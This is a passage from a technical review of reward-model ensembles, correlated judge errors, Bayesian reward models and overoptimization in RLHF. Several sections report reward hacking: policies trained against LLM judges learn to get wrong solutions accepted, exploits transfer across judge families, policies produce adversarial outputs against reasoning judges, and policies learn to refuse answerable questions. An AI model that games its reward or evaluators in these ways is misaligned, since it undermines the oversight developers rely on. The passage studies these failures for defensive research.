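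The following table compares the mean with other ways to use the five judges. The counts are the reported averages multiplied by 120.

| Rule | Average quality of selected answer | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen before the test | 0.075 | 9 |
| CARE, which models influences common to several judges | 0.092 | 11 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.100 | 12 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.108 | 13 |
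| Uncertainty-penalized rule | 0.108 | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariance | 0.108 | 13 |

No rule clearly beats the mean here. The three rules at the bottom lead it by one problem. The mean leads the best single judge by three problems, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

Only about 3% of SmolLM2's solutions were correct, so all the rules had few correct solutions to choose from. The reported averages imply that 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct solution among the 32 sampled, and that the mean chose a wrong solution for 32 of those 44 problems. A stronger policy would produce more correct solutions, and perhaps more convincing wrong ones, so the ranking of the rules could change. The audit also covers only one task. Choosing the best of 32 solutions corresponds to at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence, which is far too little to show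 whether a long training run would exploit the panel.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify an upper limit on how much the selected answer could be overrated. The limit was valid, but in all 855 cases they checked, it was no tighter than the one that follows from the range of the scores alone. They used 80 problems to estimate the variance of the error, which made the allowance for sampling uncertainty about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. A useful limit would have required roughly 100,000 pairs of answers for one task and one policy.

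### How often different models make the same mistake

The effective number near 1.5 could be specific to these five reward models, which are fairly small and include three built on DeBERTa. Errors also overlap heavily in larger surveys of general language models, though most of those surveys tested the models on answering questions rather than on evaluating answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random, and 60% on the second, compared with 33% at random.

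Two companies may offer what is essentially the same model. On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models as prompted judges. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three datasets, the judges assessed how one sentence relates to another or which of two explanations is more plausible, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses, which is close to what a reward model does. Each test used 1,000 items.

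| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

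Being in the same family made surprisingly little difference on MNLI, where the average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. It is too early to conclude that family doesn't matter, though, because the panel had only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and the gap on RewardBench was wider, at 0.11.

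Ambiguous items could account for some of the overlap. When annotators were split, a small majority decided the correct label, so nine judges who reasonably took the other side would all count as wrong. But ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The effective number was also the lowest of the four on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

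The best single judge equalled or beat the panel on every dataset, but identifying that judge requires the correct labels. The same limitation applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which the best single model was 90.5% accurate, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models. A panel may still be the safer choice for a developer who can't identify the best evaluator in advance.

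### Stronger models tend to err more alike

The evidence so far suggests that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, so averaging across families probably won't work better with future models than these results suggest.

On the second leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study's regression implies a rate of about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer raised the rate by only 2 percentage points. On the first leaderboard, the corresponding effect of accuracy was 5 points, similar to the effects of sharing a developer (7 points) or an architecture (8 points).

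Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their score compares two models' full probability distributions over the answers and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, might not avoid it.

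Goel and colleagues tested whether the trend arises because strong models fail only on hard questions, where they might all choose the same wrong answer. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two accurate models both give the true answer, and the comparison counts this as a shared error. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the surveys don't show that the trend has continued in the far stronger models of late 2026.

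A panel of strong evaluators can be more accurate than a panel of weak ones even if its members' errors are more correlated. Suppose old evaluators have an error variance of 1 and new ones have 0.5, but the correlation between evaluators' errors rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The shared part of the variance still falls, from 0.4 to 0.3. The panel improves because each evaluator is more accurate, although averaging reduces the error by less than it did before.

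Goel and colleagues also found that judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges marked other models' free-form answers without seeing the correct ones, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a much larger Llama model that was more accurate. If some members of a panel resemble the policy, the panel may therefore score it too highly from the start of training, because those members will tend to accept the mistakes it already makes.

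### Exploits that transfer between judges

These surveys measure mistakes on ordinary questions. Training pushes a policy toward whatever the judges overrate, so averaging helps mainly if an exploit that works on one judge fails on the others. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which Qwen3 policies trained on GSM8K with a judge that had no access to the correct answers. The judge passed more and more solutions while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other families accepted the wrong solutions too. If exploits transfer this easily, adding another family to the average does little to reduce the reward they earn.

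Judges can also underrate the same correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges underrate a certain kind of correct answer, the policy learns to refuse such questions even though it can answer them correctly. Replacing the single judge with a jury didn't fix this. If every judge scores an answer too low, the average is too low as well, and the worst-case rule would give a score at least as low.

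No published training run near the scale of current commercial models seems to have optimized the mean of judges from several families. The closest test of plain averaging is still the small GSM8K experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, and it is unclear how far its result applies to stronger judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports evidence that weaker judges are exploited faster, which suggests that a panel of strong ones would take longer to exploit. But it also cites a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before answering scored well with a gold judge partly by producing adversarial outputs. A stronger panel may therefore delay exploitation but make it harder to detect.

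## Reward models with an explicit approximate posterior

The ensembles described so far combine models that researchers had trained or could prompt, without working out how probable each one was given the comparisons. The ensemble mean may therefore not be close to the posterior mean, which is the average over all reward hypotheses weighted by their probability. A more direct approach is to approximate the posterior over a reward model's weights. This has had some success in best-of-n, though the gain didn't come from averaging. In image classification, where researchers can approximate the posterior much more closely, averaging over it sometimes did far worse than a few ordinary networks.

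### Posterior samples or separate optima

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian way to estimate a network's uncertainty. On this reading, each member is the result of one training run, and the fraction of runs that end in a region of weight space may not match that region's posterior probability. Adding members brings the ensemble mean closer to the average over training runs, but it doesn't remove any gap between that average and the posterior mean.

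Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, defend the view that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. They describe ordinary training as a crude approximation to the posterior that puts all the probability on one setting of the weights. An ensemble spreads the probability over several settings, which is still crude but better. In their view, an accurate average requires good solutions that make different predictions, because near-copies of one solution add little. The solutions don't have to be true samples from the posterior. By this standard, a fine-tune ensemble whose members make nearly the same predictions is a poor approximation even if every member is accurate.

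*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* proves that an ensemble can be an exact Bayesian average, but under an unusual prior. The prior gives probability 1/k to each of the k ensemble members' weight settings and zero to all others. If all k settings make the training data equally probable, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior. If they also make the data as probable as possible, this prior is one that a standard method for learning priors from data would select.

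The paper concedes that such a prior may be too strong, since it makes Bayesian inference trivial. The prior rules out every hypothesis that the training runs didn't find. The assumptions are also doubtful for reward models. If a network orders every training pair correctly, scaling up its scores always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum unless something limits the weights. Training also often stops after one or a few epochs, before reaching a maximum.

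The same paper cites work by Wild and colleagues, who kept the prior fixed and concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train together with an explicit incentive to differ. It also cites two studies by Abe and colleagues, in which a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble estimated uncertainty equally well. If this holds for reward models, an ensemble helps mainly by being more accurate.

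### How well disagreement predicts error

If the ensemble members were samples from a correct posterior, the true reward would typically differ from their mean about as much as they differ from each other. Errors should therefore be larger where the members disagree more. Gleave and Irving found only a weak rank correlation between disagreement and error, at most 0.36.

A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the posterior than it seems, because even a perfect posterior would not give a correlation of 1. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation that varies between pairs of summaries, typically by a factor of about 1.6 up or down. Someone who knew each standard deviation exactly would still find a rank correlation of only about 0.4 between the standard deviations and the sizes of the errors, since a very uncertain prediction can be right by luck. If the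 uncertainty varies much more than this between pairs, 0.36 is a poor result. A more direct test would check whether errors are as large, on average, as the disagreement implies.

Gleave and Irving also tested whether disagreement is useful for choosing which comparisons to label. They gave a 417-million-parameter model access to about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries with the human labels hidden, and let it reveal 4,096 of them. For each label, the model considered 16 random pairs and picked one. The researchers tried three ways to pick:

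- the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50
- the pair on which the members' predictions varied most
- the pair favored by one randomly chosen member (Thompson sampling)

None of them significantly beat random choice over five training seeds. The 50–50 rule can select pairs that people disagree about, and another label on such a pair adds little information. Measuring disagreement between ensemble members was meant to avoid this. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used a similar method in simulated robotics and Atari games, where it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

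Gleave and Irving attribute most of the failure to poor uncertainty estimates. They suspect the cause is that the ensemble members share one pretrained network and so resemble each other. They acknowledge that random choice may be a strong baseline in summarization, the only task they tested. Extrapolating from their results, they suggest that an ensemble of thousands of members might be good enough.

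### A Gaussian around one trained reward model

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, approximated the posterior around a single reward model. They kept a pretrained network frozen and trained a low-rank adapter on it in the usual way. The resulting adapter weights, θ_MAP, stand for the most probable setting, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The Laplace approximation then replaces the logarithm of the posterior with a quadratic function that has the same peak and the same curvature there. This makes the posterior a Gaussian:

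θ ~ N(θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹.

H measures how sharply the fit to the comparisons worsens as the weights move away from the peak. The prior is a Gaussian with variance 1/λ in every direction, centered on zero adapter weights, which leave the pretrained network unchanged.

The reward model also has to become linear in its weights, or the distribution of its scores would be hard to calculate. With g(x, y) as the gradient of the score at θ_MAP,

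r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_MAP(x, y) + g(x, y) · (θ − θ_MAP).

Each response then has a Gaussian distribution of possible rewards, with mean r_MAP(x, y) and variance Λ(x, y) = gᵀΣg.

For a linearized Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice in pair i and dᵢ is the difference between the gradients for its two responses. So the comparisons only constrain directions in weight space that change the score gap within some pair. Suppose λ = 1. A direction with curvature 99 has a posterior variance of 1/100, while a direction with no curvature keeps its prior variance of 1. If a response's score changes by 2 points per unit along the well-constrained direction, its standard deviation is 0.2. If it depends on the unconstrained direction to the same extent, its standard deviation is 2. Unfamiliar responses are more likely to depend on unconstrained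 directions, so they tend to have larger variances.

This resembles what Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended, since a linearized network with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process.

The average reward under this posterior is easy to work out. The weights are centered on θ_MAP, so the expected value of θ − θ_MAP is zero, and

E[r_θ(x, y)] = r_MAP(x, y) + g(x, y) · 0 = r_MAP(x, y).

The posterior mean is exactly the score of the ordinary trained model. An agent that maximized expected reward under this posterior would choose the same response from every batch as someone who had never heard of Bayesian inference, and it would overoptimize just as much. Any improvement must therefore come from what one does with the variance. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty, using either

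r_MAP(x, y) − k√Λ(x, y) or r_MAP(x, y) − kΛ(x, y).

Without the linear approximation, one could sample adapters from the Gaussian, score each response with every adapter and average the scores. This average could differ from the MAP score. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which linearized predictions worked better than this kind of sampling.

### Best-of-n with an uncertainty penalty

The experiment follows the best-of-n design of Coste and colleagues, with the same gold model, a policy of the same size, and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The proxy is a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which is tiny by late-2026 standards.

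With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose with n and then began to fall when n was very large. Yang and colleagues' plots show that both penalties improved on this considerably. The penalties performed about equally well for k between 1 and 10, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at lower KL. At larger values of k, up to 30, the standard deviation penalty lowered the gold reward more than the variance penalty did.

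That last difference may only reflect units. For two responses with standard deviations s₁ < s₂, the standard deviation penalty separates them by k(s₂ − s₁), and the variance penalty by k(s₂ − s₁)(s₂ + s₁). The variance penalty is therefore weaker whenever s₁ + s₂ is below 1, so it should still work at a larger k.

The two penalties also respond differently to the arbitrary level of Bradley-Terry scores. If some direction in weight space raises every score equally, it never changes the gap within a pair, so it keeps its prior variance and adds the same amount to every Λ. This doesn't change the ranking under the variance penalty, but it shrinks differences in standard deviation. Adding 4 to both variances in the earlier example raises the standard deviations from 0.2 and 2 to 2.0 and 2.8, which reduces the gap from 1.8 to 0.8. Penalizing the uncertainty of the score difference from some reference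 response would avoid this problem.

Yang and colleagues report that the penalized model also beat ensembles, and that combining the two methods helped further. The combination makes sense because the methods measure different things. A Laplace approximation describes the range of plausible weights around one solution, and an ensemble describes how far apart separate solutions are. If each of k members has a Gaussian with mean rᵢ and variance Λᵢ, and all members get equal weight, the mixture has

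mean (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ

variance (1/k) Σᵢ Λᵢ + the variance of the rᵢ.

The mean is the plain ensemble mean again, and the Laplace terms only add to the variance.

The paper also concludes that the method gives the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty. The appendix includes one answer from a heavily overoptimized model, which was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. The answer names no company and repeats phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. It received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

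The posterior covers only the adapter weights. It treats the frozen network as known, so it leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained features. It can also assign low uncertainty to a bias that the comparisons support. If they consistently favor longer answers, for example, the uncertainty about the bonus for length is fairly low, so the penalty removes little of it.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work on reward models with calibrated uncertainty. It proposes a reward model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few example preferences in the prompt, so it can adapt without retraining.

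### When faithful averaging does worse

Studying the effects of true posterior averaging requires a much better approximation than a Gaussian around one solution. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle that moves through weight space, mostly in regions where the posterior probability is high. This takes so much computation that even small networks took hours on eight GPUs.

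Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used HMC on image classifiers in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Covariate shift means the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the correct answers stay the same. On ordinary test photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the HMC average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated versions, the HMC average was 44% accurate and the single network was 69% accurate.

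The next table gives accuracies for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Mean-field variational inference, which treats all the weights as independent, is a rougher approximation than HMC.

| Test images | Single MAP network | Mean-field approximation | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
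| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |

HMC, the most faithful method, did worst with noise and brightness, and more samples didn't help. Its accuracy on brighter images was 23.7% with 10 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks did much better. With a convolutional architecture, the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90% on bright and foggy digits, where one version of the HMC average was no better than guessing.

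### Why undetermined weights keep their prior

The corner pixels of these digit images are black in every training example, which means that their value is zero. Let w be a weight that multiplies one of these pixels, and let u stand for all the other weights. Whatever w is, its product with the pixel is zero, so the probability of the training data depends only on u. If the prior treats w and u as independent, then

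p(w, u | D) ∝ p(D | u) p(u) p(w), and therefore p(w | D) = p(w).

After any number of such examples, the posterior over w is still the prior. In a posterior sample, w is therefore a random draw from the prior, while the MAP solution sets w to the prior's peak, which is zero for the usual Gaussian.

If noise gives the pixel a value c at test time, it has no effect on the MAP network. In a posterior sample, the pixel adds a random amount wc to the input of the next unit. Averaging over many samples cancels these random amounts in a linear model, but a typical unit outputs max(0, a + wc), where a comes from the other pixels. Because the unit cuts off negative values, the random amounts no longer cancel. If a = 1 and wc has a standard deviation of 5, the unit's average output is about 2.5, compared with 1 in the MAP network. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

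Izmailov and colleagues prove more generally that if some weighted sum of the input features is constant throughout the training data, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior, and the Bayesian average becomes sensitive to test inputs that break the pattern. Noise breaks many such patterns at once. Very small datasets leave more of these weight combinations undetermined, which fits their finding that with 50 training digits, the HMC average was 53.4% accurate and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate.

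Ensembles avoid the problem because they approximate the posterior less closely. Each member is close to a MAP solution, so the members and their average have small weights in the directions that the training data don't determine. The linearized Laplace method avoids it because, as Izmailov and colleagues show for linear models, an input that breaks the pattern in the training data increases the uncertainty without changing the mean.

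The prior is at least partly at fault. Using a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight amounts to assuming that corner pixels, if they ever lit up, would matter as much as any others. Izmailov and colleagues tried a prior with low variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. On digits with Gaussian noise, it raised the accuracy of a convolutional network's HMC average from 32.7% to 58.3%. It didn't significantly improve accuracy with brightness or fog, and it slightly lowered accuracy with stripes.

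### From image classifiers to reward models

This evidence comes from small image networks with random initial weights and fixed test sets, not from reward models. A similar problem could still arise in reward models if, for example, no response in the comparisons contained a table. A faithful posterior would then be as uncertain as the prior about how much tables matter. In a nonlinear network, the average score might rise or fall when tables appear, and optimizing a policy against that score would favor the cases where it rises.

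Izmailov and colleagues note that without regularization, weights that have no effect on the training data stay at their initial values. In a fine-tune ensemble, those values come from one pretrained network, so all members share them except in the new scoring layer. The members may therefore agree about tables only because they started with the same weights. This could partly explain why disagreement was such a weak guide in Gleave and Irving's experiments, and why pretrain ensembles, whose members start with different weights, did better in those of Eisenstein and colleagues.

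The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found differ because the comparisons did contain evidence about length and copying. The closest image experiment added to the training digits ten pixels that perfectly revealed the correct answer, then tested the networks on digits without them. With a convolutional architecture, a single network was 48.6% accurate, the HMC average 64.3% and an ensemble of ten 73.0%. With a fully connected architecture, the single network and the ensemble both reached about 89% and the HMC average 91%. So averaging can reduce reliance on a misleading clue, though not in every architecture. But the test digits weren't chosen to fool the average, whereas policy training reinforces any output that raises the score, including outputs that fool the average.

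## How the results compare on delay, peak quality and rival rules

Averaging several reward models usually produces better responses than using one, but quality often still declines under strong optimization. The experiments disagree more about whether a cautious rule for combining the models' scores works better than taking the mean. They disagree partly because they measure different things, since an ensemble can "delay" overoptimization in more than one sense.

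### Three measures of delay

An ensemble can move the peak in gold reward to a higher optimization pressure, raise the peak, or reduce the loss after it. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd) with d = √KL, shows how these three effects are related. Past the peak at d\* = α/2β, gold reward is β(d − d\*)² below its maximum.

Suppose a single reward model has α = 2 and β = 0.5. Gold reward then peaks at 2.0, at 4 nats. If averaging halves β, the peak moves to 16 nats and its height doubles to 4.0. If averaging instead gives α = 1 and β = 0.125, the peak still moves to 16 nats, but its height stays at 2.0. In that case the ensemble only slows optimization, and a developer could get equally good responses from the single model by stopping at 4 nats.

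In real data, too, averaging can improve one of the three measures without the others. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with base-size reward models, the judged reward peaked at λ = 0.1 both for a single model (at −0.40) and for the mean of a fine-tune ensemble (at −0.39). At the weakest penalty, the judged reward was 1.39 points below its peak for the single model and 0.92 points below for the ensemble. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds reduced this drop by a third without noticeably moving or raising the peak. With separately pretrained members, the peak moved to λ = 0.03 and rose to −0.34, and the drop shrank to 0.47.

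Only an experiment in which quality falls can locate a peak. The best-of-n runs by Coste and colleagues locate one for the mean with flipped labels, but for the conservative rules they show only that any peak lies beyond 8.4 nats. The reinforcement learning runs by Eisenstein and colleagues place each peak between neighboring values of λ, which differ by a factor of two to three, and measure its height somewhat more precisely. The loss after the peak depends on where the experiment stops, so it can be compared only within a study. Where quality never falls, as in the best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the results show which method selects better responses at a given pressure, but not whether a method delays the peak.

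### The experiments side by side

In the table, "SD" is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and the figures in nats use the usual best-of-n formula.

| Study | How members differ | Labels | Judge | Range of pressure | Ensemble mean | Best rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n | Fine-tuning seed | Gold model, 0 or 25% flipped | Same gold model | n up to 12,500 (8.4 nats) | Large gain; late decline with flipped labels | Variance-penalized: similar gain, no decline |
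| Coste and colleagues, PPO | Fine-tuning seed | Gold model, 0 or 25% flipped | Same gold model | 3,000 to 10,000 steps, with and without KL penalty | Usually beats a single model; needs a stronger penalty with flipped labels | Variance-penalized: win rate 2 to 8 points higher |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, best-of-n | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed | Human | T5-XXL; PaLM 2 for XL | n up to 64 (3.2 nats) | At or near the top | Mean minus SD: slightly ahead with some smaller models |
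| Eisenstein and colleagues, PPO | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed | Human | T5-XXL; PaLM 2 for XL | λ down to 0.01 | Declines with base models, less if pretraining differs | Mean minus SD: no consistent lead |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heads, adapters or whole models | Simulated and human | GPT-4 | n up to 200 (4.3 nats); PPO | Beats a single model | Mean minus SD: about equal |
| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | Adapters pushed apart in training | Gold model | Same gold model | Reinforcement learning | Overoptimizes | Mean minus SD: no overoptimization |
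| Ramé and colleagues | Training settings and starting checkpoints | PaLM-L, some swapped | PaLM-L and a control reward model | n up to 1,000 (5.9 nats); reinforcement learning | Two members: overoptimizes early | Averaged weights: later and higher peak |
| Wolf and colleagues | Round of data collection | Gold model | Same gold model | Four PPO rounds, past 200 nats | Little gain with 70M models, more with 160M | One model trained on all comparisons |
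| Rentschler and Roberts | Model family | None for this task | True answers | Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | Mean log-probability: accuracy collapses | None tested |
| Afrin and Shihab, math problems | Model family | Varied | True answers | n up to 32 (2.5 nats) | 12 of 120 correct | Three rules tied at 13 of 120 |

The mean does clearly worse than a cautious rule only under reinforcement learning or after thousands of samples. In the short searches, the rules are hard to tell apart, and Afrin and Shihab found that the cautious ones (worst-case and uncertainty-penalized) overstated the selected answer's quality somewhat more than the mean did.

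### How much the two main studies conflict

Coste and colleagues favor the conservative rules, while Eisenstein and colleagues report that the mean usually performs at or near the top. These findings are compatible for best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 samples, while Coste and colleagues continued to 12,500, where the mean's performance had begun to decline but it still won about as many comparisons as the other rules.

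For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues published results for the mean and the mean minus one standard deviation at every penalty, covering two tasks, three model sizes and two kinds of ensemble. When each rule is judged by its best score at any penalty, the mean wins six of these twelve comparisons, the mean minus one standard deviation wins five, and one is a tie. Their reinforcement learning tables leave out the worst-case rule, so we can't use them to check the success that Coste and colleagues had with it in PPO.

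The twelve comparisons show a pattern in fine-tune ensembles, the kind that Coste and colleagues used, but no clear one in pretrain ensembles. With fine-tune ensembles at the base size, the cautious rule of subtracting the standard deviation beat the mean on both tasks. Its best score was 1.59 against 1.50 in dialogue and −0.36 against −0.39 in summarization. At the large and XL sizes, the mean did better on both tasks. After the peak, the cautious rule could be worse than the mean. With base-size pretrain ensembles in dialogue, loosening the penalty to 0.025 left the mean's policy at 1.22 and the cautious rule's at 0.64. Most of these gaps are small and the tables give no margins of error, but the studies agree where their conditions are most alike.

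### Testing the explanations

**Synthetic and human labels.** Human labels are noisy too, because people disagree about which response is better, so noise alone doesn't separate the studies. The mean also overoptimized without noise, when Zhai and colleagues had the gold model relabel their summaries so that the labels matched its scores perfectly. The kind of error may matter more, because random flips probably cause fewer shared errors than people's consistent biases do. If so, the conservative rules would have more errors to correct in the experiments with flipped labels.

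The **size of the individual errors** is the explanation that fits the evidence best. Conservative rules helped most consistently with ensembles of small, similar reward models. Training may also have enlarged these models' errors. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model for five epochs, while Eisenstein and colleagues used validation data to choose the best checkpoint. Five epochs gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorize some of the flipped labels. Model size can't be the full explanation, though, since the conservative rules still led by about 7 points in PPO with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and flipped labels.

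**Score normalization.** Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models to keep arbitrary constants in the scores small, whereas Coste and colleagues describe only the ordinary loss. Such constants disturb only the conservative rules, so the missing correction should have hurt those rules, yet they won in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the range of the scores could have helped the conservative rules by letting one reward model dominate the mean, but neither paper reports enough to check this.

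Coste and colleagues read their curves off unfinished runs instead of training each policy to convergence. This affects every rule in the study, so it would favor the conservative rules only if they slowed the policy down, leaving it less overoptimized by step 3,000. The ensembles' results stayed stable in the run of 10,000 steps, which makes this less likely, at least with a KL penalty.

With flipped labels and 44M reward models, the mean had its own stronger KL penalty and trailed the other rules in PPO by only 2 to 3 points. With 7M and 1.3B models, it trailed by about 7 to 8. Coste and colleagues describe choosing a separate penalty for each rule only for the 44M models. If the other runs all used the small penalty, much of the larger gap could come from a poor setting for the mean. They also tuned the variance-penalized rule's weight, choosing λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed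 best. The worst-case rule has no such weight, so this tuning can't explain its success.

Most likely, the mean did worse because individual reward models made larger errors and because the KL penalty was sometimes too weak. Researchers could test this directly by flipping labels in the T5 ensembles' training data and running every rule over the same range of penalties.

### One formula for all three rules

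Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical account of when caution should help. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability toward the lower scores but pays for every departure from the original distribution. If τ is the price per nat of KL divergence, the worst result the adversary can achieve for a response with scores r₁, …, rₖ is

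−τ log((1/k) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)).

When τ is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing, so the result is close to the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. For scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, the formula gives 1.12 at τ = 10, 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.21 at τ = 0.01. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance-penalized rule.

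Hahami and colleagues then set τ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which would make the mean adequate under a strong penalty and caution important under a weak one. They acknowledge that the two quantities play different roles and that they equate them for simplicity. At a KL weight of 0.01, the variance would have a weight of 50, 100 times what Coste and colleagues used. The three scores above would then combine to about −121, although no member gave less than 0.2. A variance estimated from five members is also imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% for normally distributed scores, and a large weight magnifies that error.

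The reinforcement learning results support only part of this. In dialogue at λ = 0.3, the mean and the mean minus one standard deviation never differed by more than 0.05 points, as expected when no policy moves far from its starting point. The gaps were wider at weak penalties, but subtracting the standard deviation didn't reliably give better results.

Hahami and colleagues also say Eisenstein and colleagues found that the worst-case rule can trail the mean when an ensemble is too small or its members too correlated. The original experiments used five members throughout, so they provide no evidence about ensemble size. Correlation seems to have had the opposite effect. In best-of-n on dialogue, the worst-case rule trailed the mean by 0.03 to 0.07 points in fine-tune ensembles and by 0.07 to 0.08 in the more varied pretrain ensembles, probably because the lowest score depends more on one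 member's quirks when members differ more.

### What a judge with the same errors hides

All three measures of delay depend on the judge. If a response has true quality q and the ensemble's members share an error c, a judge that makes a fraction s of that error scores the response q + sc. If optimization lowered q by 1.0 and raised c by 1.5, an independent judge's score would fall by 1.0. With s = 0.6, the score would fall by only 0.1, and with s = 0.7 it would rise by 0.05. A judge that shares the ensemble's error therefore places the peak too late and too high, and understates the loss after it.

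A judge that shares some errors with the reward models can also exaggerate the benefit of averaging. A policy trained on one reward model can exploit that model's own errors, which the judge doesn't reward because it doesn't share them. Averaging weakens those errors, so more of the policy's remaining gains may come from shared errors, which the judge partly rewards. This is a reason to be careful with the comparisons that use T5-XXL, although the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues also beat single models when PaLM 2 was the judge.

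When one gold model supplies both the labels and the scores, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, researchers can see the full decline relative to that model but not the model's own faults. Scoring against true answers shows the decline without relying on a gold model, but the two experiments that did this tested weak evaluators on grade-school math.

### Why the curves can't settle it

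No study extends a curve far enough to show whether averaging prevents the decline or only postpones it. In the example with α = 2, halving β moved the peak from 4 to 16 nats. At 8.4 nats, where Coste and colleagues stopped, the single model's gold reward would have fallen from its peak of 2.0 to 1.6, while the ensemble's would have climbed to 3.7. A plot ending there would look as if averaging had eliminated overoptimization. Reaching the ensemble's peak would take about 24 million responses per prompt, or around 1.4 million GPU hours at the original experiment's rate.

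Reinforcement learning reaches high KL with less compute than best-of-n sampling, and in several studies quality has declined at high KL when the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward. The exceptions, such as the XL ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, come from runs with a KL penalty, and nobody has reported how those ensembles perform without one.

For best-of-n, it would take less compute to fit the curve on moderate values of n and test its predictions at larger n, as Gao and colleagues did for single reward models. A smaller but positive β for the ensemble would mean that the decline comes later, while a β indistinguishable from zero would mean that it might never come. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues report such a fit.

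## Why averaging leaves shared errors open to exploitation

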